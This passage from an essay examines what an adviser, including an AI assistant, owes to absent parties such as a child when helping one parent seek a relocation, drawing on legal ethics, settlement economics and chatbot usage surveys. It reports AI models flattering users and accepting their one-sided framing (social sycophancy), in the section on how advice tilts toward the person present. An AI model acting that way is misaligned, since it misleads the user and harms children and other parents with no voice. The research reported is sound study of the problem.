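# Weighing the interests of absent third parties when advising one side of a dispute

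## Who is affected when one side gets advice

Advice in a dispute usually goes to one side at a time. A tenant asks a law clinic about a landlord, or a separating parent asks a solicitor, a sister or a chatbot about the other parent. The adviser hears one person's account, and what that person then does also affects people who took no part in the conversation. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued about what an adviser owes these people. AI assistants have made such advice much easier to get. According to the Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, the share of American adults who ever use a chatbot rose from a third in 2024 to about half in February 2026.

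The *user* is the person asking an AI assistant for help, like a lawyer's client. The *opposing party* is the other side of the dispute, who isn't in the conversation but can usually act and find advice elsewhere. An *absent third party* is someone on neither side whom the advice affects, such as the child of two parents in a dispute. When the adviser is an AI assistant, *non-user stakeholder* covers the opposing party and the absent third parties.

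### The relocation case

Suppose a separated parent has a job offer 400 km away and wants to move there with their eight-year-old child, whom the other parent sees every week. The parent asks an AI assistant for help getting permission from the other parent or, failing that, from a court. The request is legitimate, and the assistant can quickly write a persuasive letter, a list of arguments or a draft statement for a judge. But weekly visits would no longer be practical at that distance. Alternate weekends, school holidays and video calls would have to replace them, and the assistant has only the user's description of the current arrangement.

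The other parent could lose a great deal of time with the child, but is also the person best placed to resist. An adult can refuse, hire a lawyer, put the same facts to another chatbot, or give a judge a different account of them. It is less clear how good that help will be. In *Improving children's lives*, Harker (2026), who directs the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory, a research body that studies the family courts, said that at least one party has no lawyer in four in five private family cases in England and Wales. Private cases are those between family members, rather than those the state brings. For many opposing parents, the only adviser available is probably a chatbot too.

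The child will live with the outcome longest and has the fewest ways to influence it. An eight-year-old has opinions about schools, friends and both parents, but won't consult a solicitor and learns about the plan when a parent chooses to mention it. Courts in some places appoint someone to speak for the child, but generally only once the parents are in litigation. Even then, as Harker noted, children often report feeling left out of the process while adults make decisions about them.

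The outcome also affects the grandparents who collect the child from school on Tuesdays, a half-sibling who stays behind, and the child's best friend. They have less at stake, and an adviser could never list them all. They also have little legal standing. In England, for example, a grandparent usually needs the court's permission even to apply for time with a child.

These people are all absent in three ways: they have no voice in the conversation, they don't know it is taking place, and they have no power to object to what comes out of it. Fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place.

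The other parent has no voice or knowledge of the plan while the user is typing, but gains both when the letter arrives. This parent mainly needs an honest letter that comes early enough to answer. Withholding knowledge can also weaken the other parent's power to object. If the user signs a lease, enrols the child in the new school over the summer and writes in September, the other parent still has a formal right to object, but it is much less useful because the child has already started a new life.

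Notifying the child does almost no good, since an eight-year-old who learns that a parent has been asking an AI assistant about the move can only worry about it. Because the child has no voice in the conversation, somebody needs to find out what the child wants and needs and bring it in. The child also has no power over the outcome, so either a person with authority should check the result or the adviser should hold back from some kinds of help. A grandparent, by contrast, may know all about the plan and have already told the family what they think. In that case, the useful step could be as small as the assistant asking who else looks after the child.

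### How parents settle custody

A custody dispute is about where a child lives, how much time the child spends with each parent and who makes the important decisions. If the parents cannot agree, one of them applies to a court. The judge can usually ask a welfare professional for a report (in England, often from Cafcass, the children's court advisory service), hears both parents, and makes an order if they still disagree. Almost everywhere, the judge applies the *best-interests standard*, the rule that custody should depend on what is best for the particular child. In England, section 1 of the Children Act 1989 makes the child's welfare the court's paramount consideration and lists factors to weigh, including the child's wishes in light of age and understanding, the child's needs, and the likely effect of a change in circumstances. Pink Tape's *Lawyer v AI [2025] PT (Fam)* (2025), a post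 on an English family barrister's blog, advises parents without lawyers to apply that section to their own facts instead of relying on case law from a chatbot.

In the relocation case, the judge would be comparing two futures for the child. The child could move to a new city with a better-paid parent and see less of the other, or stay in the present city with both parents, one of whom might be resentful. Critics doubt that anyone can reliably make that comparison.

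Most divorcing parents never ask a judge to settle a dispute over their children. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Mnookin and Kornhauser, 1979) estimated that probably fewer than 10% of American divorces involved a dispute contested in court. It also cited an English study in which parents fought over custody or visits at a hearing in only 6.9% of cases with minor children. These figures come from the 1970s and are weak evidence of today's rates.

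Court review is often a weak safeguard for a child whose parents settle privately. Courts could reject any agreement about a child but approved nearly all of them. The same English study found that judges changed the child's residence in 0.6% of uncontested cases and had a welfare report in 8.2%. In Connecticut the average uncontested divorce hearing took four minutes. Mnookin and Kornhauser gave several reasons for this: parents who agree don't want to volunteer damaging facts, the legal standard is too vague for a judge to know when to overrule them, and a court has little control over what a family does after the hearing.

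The law still shapes the deal, because each parent knows roughly what a court would order without one. In Mnookin and Kornhauser's simplified example, courts always give custody to mothers and two weekends a month to fathers. Neither parent would accept terms that left them worse off than that. Within those limits, the father might offer money for more time, or the mother might offer him more time because she finds full-time care a burden. Mnookin and Kornhauser called the expected court outcome a bargaining endowment, meaning the bargaining chips that the legal rule gives each parent. They listed four other influences on the result: the parents' preferences, their uncertainty about the court and attitude to risk, the costs of negotiating and litigating, and strategic behaviour.

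Parents' attitudes to risk strongly affect what they will concede. If a coin toss decided custody, each parent could expect half the child's time on average, but a parent who dreads getting nothing would accept a guaranteed share of less than half to avoid the toss. Relocation disputes carry a similar risk because the child either moves or stays. The parent who is more afraid of losing will concede more, and that may not be the parent whose proposal is worse for the child.

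Advice can change which settlements a parent will accept. Suppose the moving parent values winning at V, expects to win with probability p, and would spend C on the fight. If that parent is neutral about risk and losing is worth zero, a settlement has to be worth at least pV − C. With V at 100, p at 0.5 and C at 20, the parent will settle for anything above 30. If a chatbot's encouraging answer raises p to 0.8 and its free drafting cuts C to 5, the minimum rises to 75, though nothing about the child has changed. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is ordinary settlement economics. The child's welfare affects it only through V, to the extent that the parent cares about it, and through p, to the extent that the parent correctly guesses what a judge would think best.

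Mnookin and Kornhauser nevertheless favoured letting parents decide, because parents know the child better than a judge does, they have to carry out the arrangement, and an agreement does less damage to the child's relationship with each of them than a courtroom defeat. Judges can get it wrong as well as parents, and if nobody can say with confidence what is best, nobody can easily show that the parents made a mistake. Mnookin and Kornhauser also acknowledged that an angry parent might keep up a hopeless custody fight simply to punish the other, at the child's expense.

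This is a good argument for settlement, and it seems to depend on both parents sharing what they know about the child. It is weaker if an adviser coaches one of them to leave out inconvenient facts. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, a later reply based on interviews with a small sample of recently divorced men and women, qualifies the argument further. It proposes that the law's influence on a settlement depends on how people frame their claim, how they involve lawyers and which informational networks they draw on, all of which a chatbot can now influence.

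### What people are asking chatbots

The most direct evidence comes from JUSTICE, a British legal charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group. They surveyed 3,287 people in the UK between December 2025 and January 2026. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 of them had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and that 233 of those (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help. The rate was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64.

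JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) includes family law among the topics in the 77 conversations that participants shared, but gives no separate figure for it. One prompt it reproduces began "Act as a senior UK family law solicitor and strategic divorce advisor" and went on to request tactical advice, which meant asking the AI to take the user's side.

Only 6% of chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone. On average, chatbot users drew on 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, but they were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% compared with 44.6%). The survey cannot show whether those who did not consult a solicitor used the chatbot instead of one or would have gone without one anyway.

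Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) has a far larger sample but is no better for counting custody questions. The company, which makes the Claude models, classified about 38,000 of 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 as requests for personal guidance, roughly 6%. Relationships made up 12% of these. The company put each conversation in one category by its main topic, with separate categories for legal matters and parenting, so custody questions are probably spread across all three. Some users told Claude they had come to it because they could not get or afford a professional.

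The rate for custody could be higher or lower than JUSTICE's 16.3%. A 2025 survey of over 4,100 people in the US and UK suggests it may be lower. *Few trust AI to handle divorces, survey reveals*, in Today's Family Lawyer, reports that only 17% would be comfortable using AI to assist with divorce proceedings, while 47% would trust it to help write a will. But the survey, commissioned by the legal technology company Robin AI, measured comfort rather than use, and a parent with a hearing next week and no lawyer may well use a tool that makes them uncomfortable.

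*Artificial intelligence & justice*, Sargeant's (2026) evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation, describes a Czech study by Kuk and Harašta of 3,847 queries from 1,252 users of a GPT-4-based legal tool. In 70.1% of the queries the user gave no factual context, and 35.1% sought advice on what to do. If parents write about custody in the same way, even their own account of the dispute often leaves out the child.

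*AI används för att ge råd i skilsmässor* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish article drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the researcher Damien Charlotin has found 148 family-law decisions in which judges noted invented citations or other AI-related errors. More than 100 of them are from 2026. For the UK, across all areas of law, Sargeant reports at least 37 cases by April 2026 in which people without lawyers had used AI to prepare documents. Both counts are minimums, because the UK cases were identified through invented citations and Charlotin's include only errors that a judge put on record. Neither would include a sensible, accurate AI-assisted letter to the other parent.

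These errors also affect the opposing party. Local Government Lawyer reports that Lord Justice Baker, an English appeal judge, warned that invented legal authorities risk misleading the court and bring emotional strain and financial costs for all parties.

Lawyers' impressions are more dramatic than the measurements. Stenlund reports that 80% of 133 attorneys at the American family-law firm Cordell & Cordell said clients had sent them letters, draft filings or strategies that they suspected came from AI. That figure counts lawyers who have seen at least one such document, not clients who use AI. In Canada, Fine and Dominitz (2026) write in *The risks of AI in family law* that AI use in family cases has increased sharply. The barrister behind Pink Tape describes parents' documents with "a whiff of AI" but calls the evidence anecdotal. Lawyers are likely to notice the overblown drafts and miss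 the good ones, so their reports are better evidence that people use AI in these cases than of how common it is or how much harm it does.

Stenlund describes an American businessman who wanted to lower his support payments to a former partner and read in a chatbot's reply that he had a good chance. The reply didn't account for how complicated his finances were, and it took more lawyers and a forensic review before the court began to reconsider the payments. In the earlier arithmetic, this is an overestimate of p. Cheaper drafting lowers C, and some of that is plainly good. Solicitors Journal's *Does AI Help Or Hinder Litigants-in-Person in the Family Court?* points to explanations of court stages and help with application forms. Harker reports a growing worry that the same ease will lead more parents to bring claims.

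In March 2026 the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory updated its 2024 briefing on AI in family justice. The briefing covers the use of AI to improve families' experience of the courts, save administrative time and support decisions, according to Social Work Today's *Could AI improve the experiences for those in the family justice system?* (2026). Its examples include a Cafcass virtual agent that was answering about 2,500 queries a month in late 2024, and Modria, a platform that gathers information about a dispute, identifies where the parties agree and differ, and proposes solutions before any mediation. It also lists bias, privacy and invented information as risks, and recommends that the use of AI be "informed by what children and parents want" (quoted in Today's Family Lawyer's *Briefing paper spotlights AI benefits and risks in family justice system*). A platform like Modria works on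 the disagreement between both parties, whereas the assistant in the relocation case has only one parent's account and goal, and may have done its work before any court, mediator or Cafcass officer knows that the family exists.

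## What an adviser for one side owes to everyone else

In traditional legal ethics, a lawyer owes people other than the client very little beyond honesty and obedience to the law. This view, called *neutral partisanship*, holds that a lawyer should pursue the client's lawful aims without judging them or weighing the harm to others. Lord Brougham put it most starkly in 1820, while defending Queen Caroline before the House of Lords, saying that an advocate "knows but one person in all the world", the client.

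A solicitor who took this view of the relocation case would build the strongest honest argument for the move and leave the child's welfare to the judge. Even defenders of neutral partisanship agree that the solicitor couldn't forge a school report or lie to the court. They and their critics disagree about harm that the solicitor can lawfully cause. For example, a statement for the judge might accurately list every visit the other parent has missed in four years but leave out the reasons. That could help the client a little but leave the parents unable to speak to each other for the rest of the child's school years.

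### Reasons to take the client's side

Charles Fried's *The Lawyer as Friend* (1976) starts from the ordinary belief that people may put friends and family ahead of strangers who need help more. Fried argued that a lawyer is a friend for a limited purpose. The law is so complicated that people can lose control of their own affairs unless someone takes up their interests as a friend would, so a lawyer's partiality is as respectable as a friend's. In Fried's view, a lawyer may use the legal system in a way that produces an injustice, for example by pleading a time limit to defeat a debt that the client really owes, because the system is then responsible for the result. But the lawyer may not personally deceive or abuse the people on the other side.

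Fried's lawyer could therefore ask a court to approve a move that ends the child's weekly visits with the other parent, but couldn't mislead that parent about the date. The analogy is less helpful about the child, because friendship can explain why someone favours the parent but not why they should ignore the child. Edward Dauer and Arthur Leff replied in 1977 that Fried's friend is an odd one, who takes payment and expects no friendship in return. A real friend of the parent might well know the child too, and would feel free to ask what will happen to the visits.

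Stephen Pepper's *The Lawyer's Amoral Ethical Role* (1986) relies on the client's autonomy instead. The law gives people tools for running their own lives, such as contracts, wills and custody applications, and most people need a lawyer to use them. A lawyer who refuses on moral grounds to help with a lawful aim therefore removes a choice the law had left open. If lawyers did this routinely, people's rights would depend on the conscience of whichever lawyer they could find, which Pepper warned would mean rule by an oligarchy of lawyers. But he admitted that many lawyers treat the law as a prediction of what officials will do, so a client of an amoral lawyer may meet no moral limits at all. His remedy was for lawyers to talk to clients about the morality of their plans and refuse to help only in extreme cases.

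David Luban answered Pepper in *The Lysistratian Prerogative* (1986). He argued that the freedom to choose can be good even when the choice itself is bad, so the value of autonomy doesn't settle whether a lawyer should help with a particular choice. People also restrain one another all the time by refusing to go along with things that are legal, and Luban saw no reason why lawyers alone should give up that power.

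Pepper's argument is also weaker in the relocation case, because it works best for choices about the client's own life, such as taking the job. The parent is also choosing the child's home, school and contact with the other parent, and a lawyer who defers to the parent's autonomy does not protect the child's. Pepper's view still gives a lawyer who dislikes relocation in general a good reason not to stop this parent from asking for permission.

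W. Bradley Wendel, in *Lawyers and Fidelity to Law* (2010), defended much of the traditional role on different grounds. He argued that people disagree about justice, including about how to bring up children, and that the law is a settlement that lets them live together. Lawyers respect that settlement by working for the client's legal entitlements. They shouldn't replace those entitlements with their own moral views, or stretch the law to get the client something the client has no right to when the law is read in good faith.

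In a custody dispute, this means that the parent is entitled to a decision under the best-interests standard, but not to take the child 400 km away over the other parent's objection. A lawyer faithful to that law has to argue about the child's welfare and shouldn't try to win by wearing the other parent down. The duty to consider the child's interests therefore comes from the law and doesn't depend on the lawyer's private morality. But the standard is vague, so two lawyers reading it in equally good faith could agree that the child's welfare is the issue and disagree about nearly everything else.

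### Reasons to look past the client

Richard Wasserstrom wrote *Lawyers as Professionals* (1975) soon after the Watergate scandal, in which many of the offenders were lawyers. He argued that a lawyer's role lets them ignore considerations that would matter to anyone else, so that they live in a "simplified moral world". In one of his examples, a client wants a will that disinherits her children because of their views on the Vietnam War. A lawyer who follows the conventional view of the role would draft it, even though a neighbour asked to help might object.

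Wasserstrom thought the role was much easier to justify in criminal defence than elsewhere. The will and the relocation are both lawful requests that disadvantage the client's children. An eight-year-old's claim to regular time with a parent seems stronger than an adult's claim to an inheritance, so anyone uneasy about the will should probably be more uneasy about a solicitor who advises on the relocation and never mentions the child.

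William Simon proposed in *Ethical Discretion in Lawyering* (1988) and *The Practice of Justice* (1998) that lawyers should do whatever seems most likely to promote justice in the circumstances. By justice he meant the legal merits, not the lawyer's personal code. The less reliable the procedure, the more responsibility the lawyer takes for the result. If the other parent has a good solicitor, a welfare professional has met the child and the judge has two days to hear the case, the moving parent's lawyer can argue hard and trust the process. If the other parent has no lawyer and tends to sign whatever they are sent, the lawyer should care more about whether the terms are fair.

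Simon's approach fits the relocation case well, but it requires information the lawyer may not have. The lawyer has heard only one parent's account and may never meet the child. Lawyers would also exercise the discretion differently, which is Pepper's complaint again.

### The compromise in family law

Professional rules in the United States mostly allow lawyers to raise other people's interests but don't require them to act on those interests, and the client still sets the goal. Rule 2.1 of the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, which nearly every state has adopted in some form, requires a lawyer to give candid advice and exercise independent judgement, and permits the lawyer to refer to "moral, economic, social and political factors". The official comment adds that narrowly legal advice may be of little value where effects on other people are the main concern.

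A lawyer following Rule 2.1 could tell the relocating parent that the judge will ask about the lost visits, that a move in the middle of the school year would be hard on the child, and that it would be decent to offer the other parent most of the summer. The parent could reject all of this advice and the lawyer could still represent them. Rule 4.4 forbids tactics that have no substantial purpose except to embarrass, delay or burden a third person. It probably doesn't forbid the list of missed visits, because the list also has an obvious legal purpose.

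The American Academy of Matrimonial Lawyers went further in *Bounds of Advocacy*, which it revised in 2000. The Academy thought that the general codes' emphasis on zealous representation did not always suit families. It advises that a parent's lawyer should consider the children's welfare, try to minimise the harm the divorce does to them, and not let the client contest custody for financial leverage or out of vindictiveness. The Academy reconciled this with loyalty to the client by pointing out that parents already have a duty to their children, which a lawyer who considers the children's welfare helps them fulfil.

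That reasoning is attractive because it applies to a child and not to every stranger a dispute might affect. It gives the other parent much less consideration, and the child's best friend none. *Bounds of Advocacy* is voluntary, though, and its rule about leverage is hard to apply. If the relocating parent admits that the job offer is a bluff to get better financial terms, the lawyer should have no part in it. But Mnookin and Kornhauser described parents who trade money against time with their children in ordinary bargaining, which can look much the same from outside.

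### The adversary-system excuse

Neutral partisanship has to explain why a lawyer may do something that would be wrong for a neighbour. Luban examined the usual explanation in *The Adversary System Excuse* (1983) and at greater length in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988). He set it out as a chain of justification:

1. The harmful act is acceptable because the lawyer's professional duty requires it.
2. The duty is acceptable because the lawyer's role depends on it.
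3. The role is acceptable because the adversary system depends on it.
4. The adversary system is acceptable because it does enough good.

The excuse can be no stronger than its last step. Luban thought that step was strong in criminal defence, where partisan lawyers protect individuals from the state. In civil cases he found little reason to believe that two partisan presentations uncover the truth better than an investigation led by a judge, as in Germany. He accepted the civil adversary system only because it is no worse than the alternatives and replacing it would be disruptive. He thought such a modest justification couldn't excuse serious harm to other people.

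Even someone who thinks better of the adversary system than Luban did has to show that it is operating in the case at hand. The system is supposed to work because each interest has an advocate and a neutral judge hears them all before deciding. One lawyer's exaggeration then does limited damage, because the opponent will answer it and the judge will discount it.

A contested relocation hearing partly meets these conditions. A neutral judge decides, and each parent can answer the other. But many parents have no lawyer, as Harker noted, so one side's advocacy is often much weaker. The child usually has no lawyer either. A welfare report, if the court orders one, can make up for some of that. The judge also has a legal duty to put the child first.

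When parents settle privately, no judge decides anything before they agree. Murray Schwartz argued in *The Professionalism and Accountability of Lawyers* (1978) that a lawyer who negotiates shouldn't have an advocate's freedom from moral responsibility, because there is no impartial decision-maker to rely on. A judge may approve the agreement later, but the brief hearings that Mnookin and Kornhauser described could hardly have corrected a one-sided account.

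The excuse has two defenses. The first is that the law still constrains the deal, because each parent compares it with what a court would order. It does, but each parent has to predict what the court would order, and that prediction comes partly from the adviser. The second is that the opposing parent will speak up for the child. This parent often will, and may supply much of what the court needs to hear about the child's friendships or fear of moving. But the opposing parent also wants something. If the moving parent offers to drop a claim for money in return for consent, both adults may be content with terms that neither would have chosen if thinking only of the child, and then nobody in the negotiation has a reason to object.

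The excuse is therefore weakest in the situation most separating parents are in. It is a better defense of what a lawyer does to the other parent than of what happens to the child.

### The mediator's version of the problem

Mediators have had a similar debate, even though they take no side. In *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem* (1981), Lawrence Susskind wrote about disputes over projects such as dams and power plants, which affect many people who take no part in the negotiations, including some not yet born. He argued that mediators should accept responsibility for ensuring that the agreement protects these people's interests and is fair and stable overall. Otherwise, a deal between a developer and a few organised groups could shift the burdens onto everyone else.

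Joseph Stulberg replied in the same volume of the *Vermont Law Review* that this would ruin the mediator's job. Parties tell a mediator things they wouldn't tell an opponent because they believe the mediator has no stake in the terms. If the mediator is quietly working for absent people, the parties should treat the mediator as another negotiator, and they will say less. Stulberg thought a mediator could still ask whether an agreement would survive objections from people outside the room. That question serves the parties, who want a deal that lasts.

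The main question is whether someone can protect absent people without losing the trust of those present. Family mediation takes a middle position. The *Model Standards of Practice for Family and Divorce Mediation*, which American professional bodies developed around 2000, direct mediators to help participants work out how to promote their children's best interests, but the parents still make the decisions.

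An adviser to one parent isn't neutral to begin with, so the part of Stulberg's objection about neutrality doesn't apply, but the part about candour does. A parent who suspects that the adviser is secretly on the other side will leave out awkward facts, and the child will be worse off. The adviser can greatly reduce this risk by discussing the child's interests openly, as something the judge and the other parent will certainly raise.

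### One assistant for both parents

Conflict-of-interest rules stop a solicitor from representing both parents against each other, but nothing comparable stops the parents from asking the same AI assistant for advice in separate conversations.

This strengthens the adversary-system excuse in one respect. Two parents who can't afford lawyers would each have a capable adviser, and the advisers would be about equally capable, which the courts have rarely managed to provide. The best part of Pepper's argument also still applies, since both parents gain access to the law.

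Fried's argument is weaker. A friend may favor one person because of their relationship, but an assistant that will favor the opponent in another conversation has no special tie to either. The obvious alternative justification for its partiality is that the two conversations will balance out. This is the adversary-system excuse again, which requires a judge and someone to represent the child. Two conversations with the same model may also omit the same facts. If neither parent mentions that the child has a half-sibling or is being assessed for dyslexia, the assistant can miss this in both conversations.

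Encouragement on both sides doesn't cancel out either. As in the earlier settlement arithmetic, suppose the parents are dividing something worth 100. If each expects to win with probability 0.5 and would spend 20 on a court fight, each will settle for anything above 30, which leaves 40 to bargain over. Now suppose encouraging conversations with the assistant raise both estimates to 0.8, and cheaper drafting cuts each parent's costs to 5. Each then wants at least 75, so they go to court, although their estimates can't both be right. If the assistant had given them consistent odds of 0.6 and 0.4, they would have wanted 55 and 35, and could still have settled. The extra fight also harms the child, which this calculation leaves out.

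A partisan solicitor affects the families on one caseload, whereas an AI company's decision about how far its assistant takes sides applies to every parent who asks, much like a rule of procedure. The company therefore seems to have more responsibility than any single lawyer for the overall effect on children. This scale also makes Pepper's warning about oligarchy more serious, because a handful of companies would be deciding which lawful plans deserve help.

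### OpenAI's rules for its models

The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, sets out how the company intends its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to understand human values well enough to use good judgement where their instructions run out, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version's five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

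Those descriptions plainly cover a child whose parent wants to move. It is less clear how much difference they make, because the chain of command is "fundamentally unchanged", according to Mowshowitz's (2026) comparison of the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The chain ranks instructions by source, starting with root rules that nobody can override, followed by instructions from OpenAI, the developer of an application and the user. Guidelines come last, and even hints from context can override them.

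Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025), a model should consider the plausible goals and preferences of third parties when it interprets an instruction. So if a relocating parent asks for "a letter about the move" without specifying a tone, the other parent's likely reaction is a reason to write a civil one. If the relocating parent clearly asks for a severe letter, the model has less to interpret.

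The same document forbids models to pursue goals of their own, including "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality". In one example, a user is in a difficult situation with a peer. The model may suggest ways to approach the peer but must never message the peer on its own initiative. In the relocation case, then, the assistant can't warn the other parent. It also shouldn't refuse a request unless the chain of command requires it to. When a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, OpenAI counts a reply that opens with ethical questions as a violation.

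Other people get some firm protection. Root rules forbid a model to disclose private information about them or help with illicit behaviour, and when a user has a legitimate goal but an illegitimate method, the model should help only with the goal. In OpenAI's example, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should decline, then explain how to appeal or follow up with the insurer. A parent who asked for a fabricated school report would presumably get the same treatment. The rule against gratuitous abuse of individuals is weaker, because a user can explicitly lift it where no other rule applies.

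OpenAI also told models to prefer actions that cause little disruption to users and "non-users". This was a root rule in 2025, but Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 revision made controlling side effects a user-level principle, which users can explicitly override. He also cites an AI model's opinion that this changes little in practice. The principle mainly concerns actions the model takes itself, like sending an email or deleting a file. It would matter much more if the parent had an agent that could enrol the child in a new school than if the parent only wanted a draft.

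OpenAI's reason for ranking instructions this way is close to Pepper's. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that training models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society would put OpenAI "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Pepper feared that lawyers would be in that position. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, add that the company's rules do not replace the legal, professional or ethical obligations that should influence how people use AI, so the parent still has a duty to the child.

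The 2026 text leaves room for something like Rule 2.1. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model can raise such considerations without treating its guess about the user's later view as a decision the user has made. The other parent's hurt enters this reasoning only if the user would come to care about it, so the assistant has little to appeal to with a parent who feels no regret. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that a model may take a side when asked but should otherwise be objective, and that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

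Together, these rules resemble neutral partisanship with honest advice added. The assistant would help with the relocation letter, could mention the child, and would refuse to invent evidence. The rules would probably allow the selective but accurate list of missed visits.

### Limits, weights and vetoes

The positions so far disagree partly because they have different kinds of duty in mind. A duty to an absent person can take three forms:

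- A *limit on means* rules out certain methods whatever they would achieve. Fried's ban on deceiving the other side is one, and so is OpenAI's refusal to help forge a signature.
- A *weight* counts the absent person's loss against the user's gain. A large enough gain can outweigh the loss.
- A *veto* rules out an outcome once the loss to the absent person is serious enough, however much the user would gain. An adviser might refuse any part in a plan that would return a child to a violent home.

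Limits on means are the easiest to apply, because the adviser needs to know only what the user proposes to do. But they don't rule out an honest, courteous request for something that would be terrible for the child. A veto covers that case but not moderate losses below its threshold, and most relocations probably fall in that range. Giving the child's interests a weight covers every case, but it is the hardest to apply because the adviser has to estimate both the gain and the loss.

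Let G be the user's gain, L the absent person's loss and w the *third-party weight*, which is how much one unit of the absent person's welfare counts against one unit of the user's. Help passes the test if G is greater than wL, that is, if w is below G/L. If the parent would gain 10 from moving and the child would lose 6, helping with the move passes if w is below about 1.67. If the parent would gain 1 from a hostile court statement compared with a fair one, and the child would lose 4, helping with the hostile statement passes only if w is below 0.25.

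| Third-party weight (w) | Move: 10 − 6w | Hostile statement: 1 − 4w |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 7 | −1 |
| 1 | 4 | −3 |
| 2 | −2 | −7 |

An adviser who gives the child's interests half the weight of the parent's and one who weighs them equally will both help with the move and decline to write the hostile statement. The same is true for any weight between 0.25 and 1.67. The weight may therefore matter more for the means than for the goal, because even a small concern for the child rules out the hostile statement, whereas stopping the move takes a weight well above equality. One practical reason to expect this pattern is that a user can usually get most of what a harmful method offers from a gentler one, while there may be no gentler substitute for the move itself.

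The pattern depends on the hostile statement not deciding the case. If the move is worth 10 to the parent, a gain of 1 means that the statement raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points. The child would lose 6 from the move, so those ten points account for 0.6 of the child's loss, and the hostility accounts for the other 3.4. If the statement instead raised the chance of winning by 80 points, the parent would gain 8 and the child would lose 4.8 + 3.4 = 8.2, so the statement would pass at any weight on the child's interests below about 0.98. A desperate parent who believes that only an attack will work is making this calculation, perhaps with a bad estimate of the 80 points.

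The opposing parent's interests count too. If that parent loses 5 from the move and the adviser gives this loss full weight, the move is acceptable only when the child's weight is below 5/6, or about 0.83, so an adviser who counts all three people equally would no longer help. An adviser who thinks the adversary-system excuse covers the opposing parent, because that parent can answer back, could discount the loss. Giving it half weight raises the limit on the child's weight to 1.25. The decision can therefore depend on whether the opposing parent really is able to respond.

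All of this assumes that one person's gains and another's losses can be measured on a common scale. Lionel Robbins, in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), argued that no observation could test such a comparison. John Harsanyi (1955) proposed that people make these comparisons by imagining themselves in each person's position, with that person's tastes, and that human psychology is similar enough for this to work. An adult who tries to imagine being this particular eight-year-old relies heavily on that similarity, and how well anyone can estimate the child's loss is a separate problem.

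The meaning of w also depends on the units used to measure the child's welfare. If the units were half the size, the losses of 6 and 4 would become 12 and 8, and the limits on w would fall from 1.67 and 0.25 to 0.83 and 0.125. But the first limit would still be 6.67 times the second. That ratio depends only on the parent's gain from the move relative to the statement, and the child's loss from the move relative to the statement, so it involves no comparison between the parent and the child. An adviser can therefore conclude that the hostile statement is harder to justify than the move without knowing how to compare a parent's career with a child's weekends. Deciding whether to help with the move at all does require that comparison, unless the adviser leaves the decision to the parent or a court.

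## How advice tilts toward the person who is present

To weigh a child's interests, an adviser needs to estimate what the child stands to lose, and that estimate usually comes from the parent who is asking. In the earlier example, the parent would gain 10 from the move and the child would lose 6, so an adviser who gave the child a weight of 2 would calculate 10 − 2 × 6 = −2 and not help. If the parent describes only half of the child's loss, an adviser with the same principles calculates 10 − 2 × 3 = 4 and helps. Because people tend to describe disputes in their own favour, these errors don't cancel out over many conversations.

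### What a single account leaves out

The teller hides some of the missing facts but is unaware of many others. The child may have told only the other parent about being bullied. Both parents may also leave out a fact that helps neither, such as the child's dread of changing schools.

An adviser who expects omissions can correct for them only in part. Suppose eight facts bear on the move, four in favour and four against, and the parent mentions all four in favour but only one against. An adviser who knows that people usually leave out three quarters of the facts against them can work out that there are probably about four facts against the move, and be less confident as a result. But the adviser still doesn't know what the other three are, and one might be that the child has panic attacks when away from the other parent.

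The person telling the story also chooses the question. Someone who asks "How do I get my ex to stop blocking the move?" assumes that the move is reasonable and the objection is not. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a set of tests that measures how often a model accepts assumptions like these. It found that eight models accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies to personal advice questions, compared with 60% of human replies.

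The same researchers use the term *social sycophancy* for excessive protection of the user's self-image. They took the idea from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who used "face" to mean the self-image a person tries to maintain around others. A reply can protect it by praising the user or by avoiding a correction. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of replies and humans in 22%. Sympathy is often the right response to someone going through a separation, so this gap is weaker evidence of a fault than the gap in framing.

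Advisers also have reasons to please the person they are advising. A sister wants to stay on good terms, and a solicitor wants to keep the client. Developers train chatbots partly on people's preferences between replies, and Cheng and colleagues found that datasets of these preferences reward socially sycophantic behaviour. The Decoder describes an Anthropic study that searched about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for cases where the AI might weaken people's control over their own decisions. The people affected at first rated those conversations positively. When one parent asks for advice about a custody dispute, the other parent and the child can't rate the reply.

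### Bargaining over a third person's share

People neglected absent parties long before chatbots existed, and economists have measured this in experiments with money. In *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining* (Güth and van Damme 1993, final version 1998), groups of three divided 120 points, worth 12 Dutch guilders. One player proposed a division that gave everyone at least 5 points. A second player, the responder, could accept or reject it, and if the responder rejected it, all three got nothing. The third player, the dummy, made no decisions.

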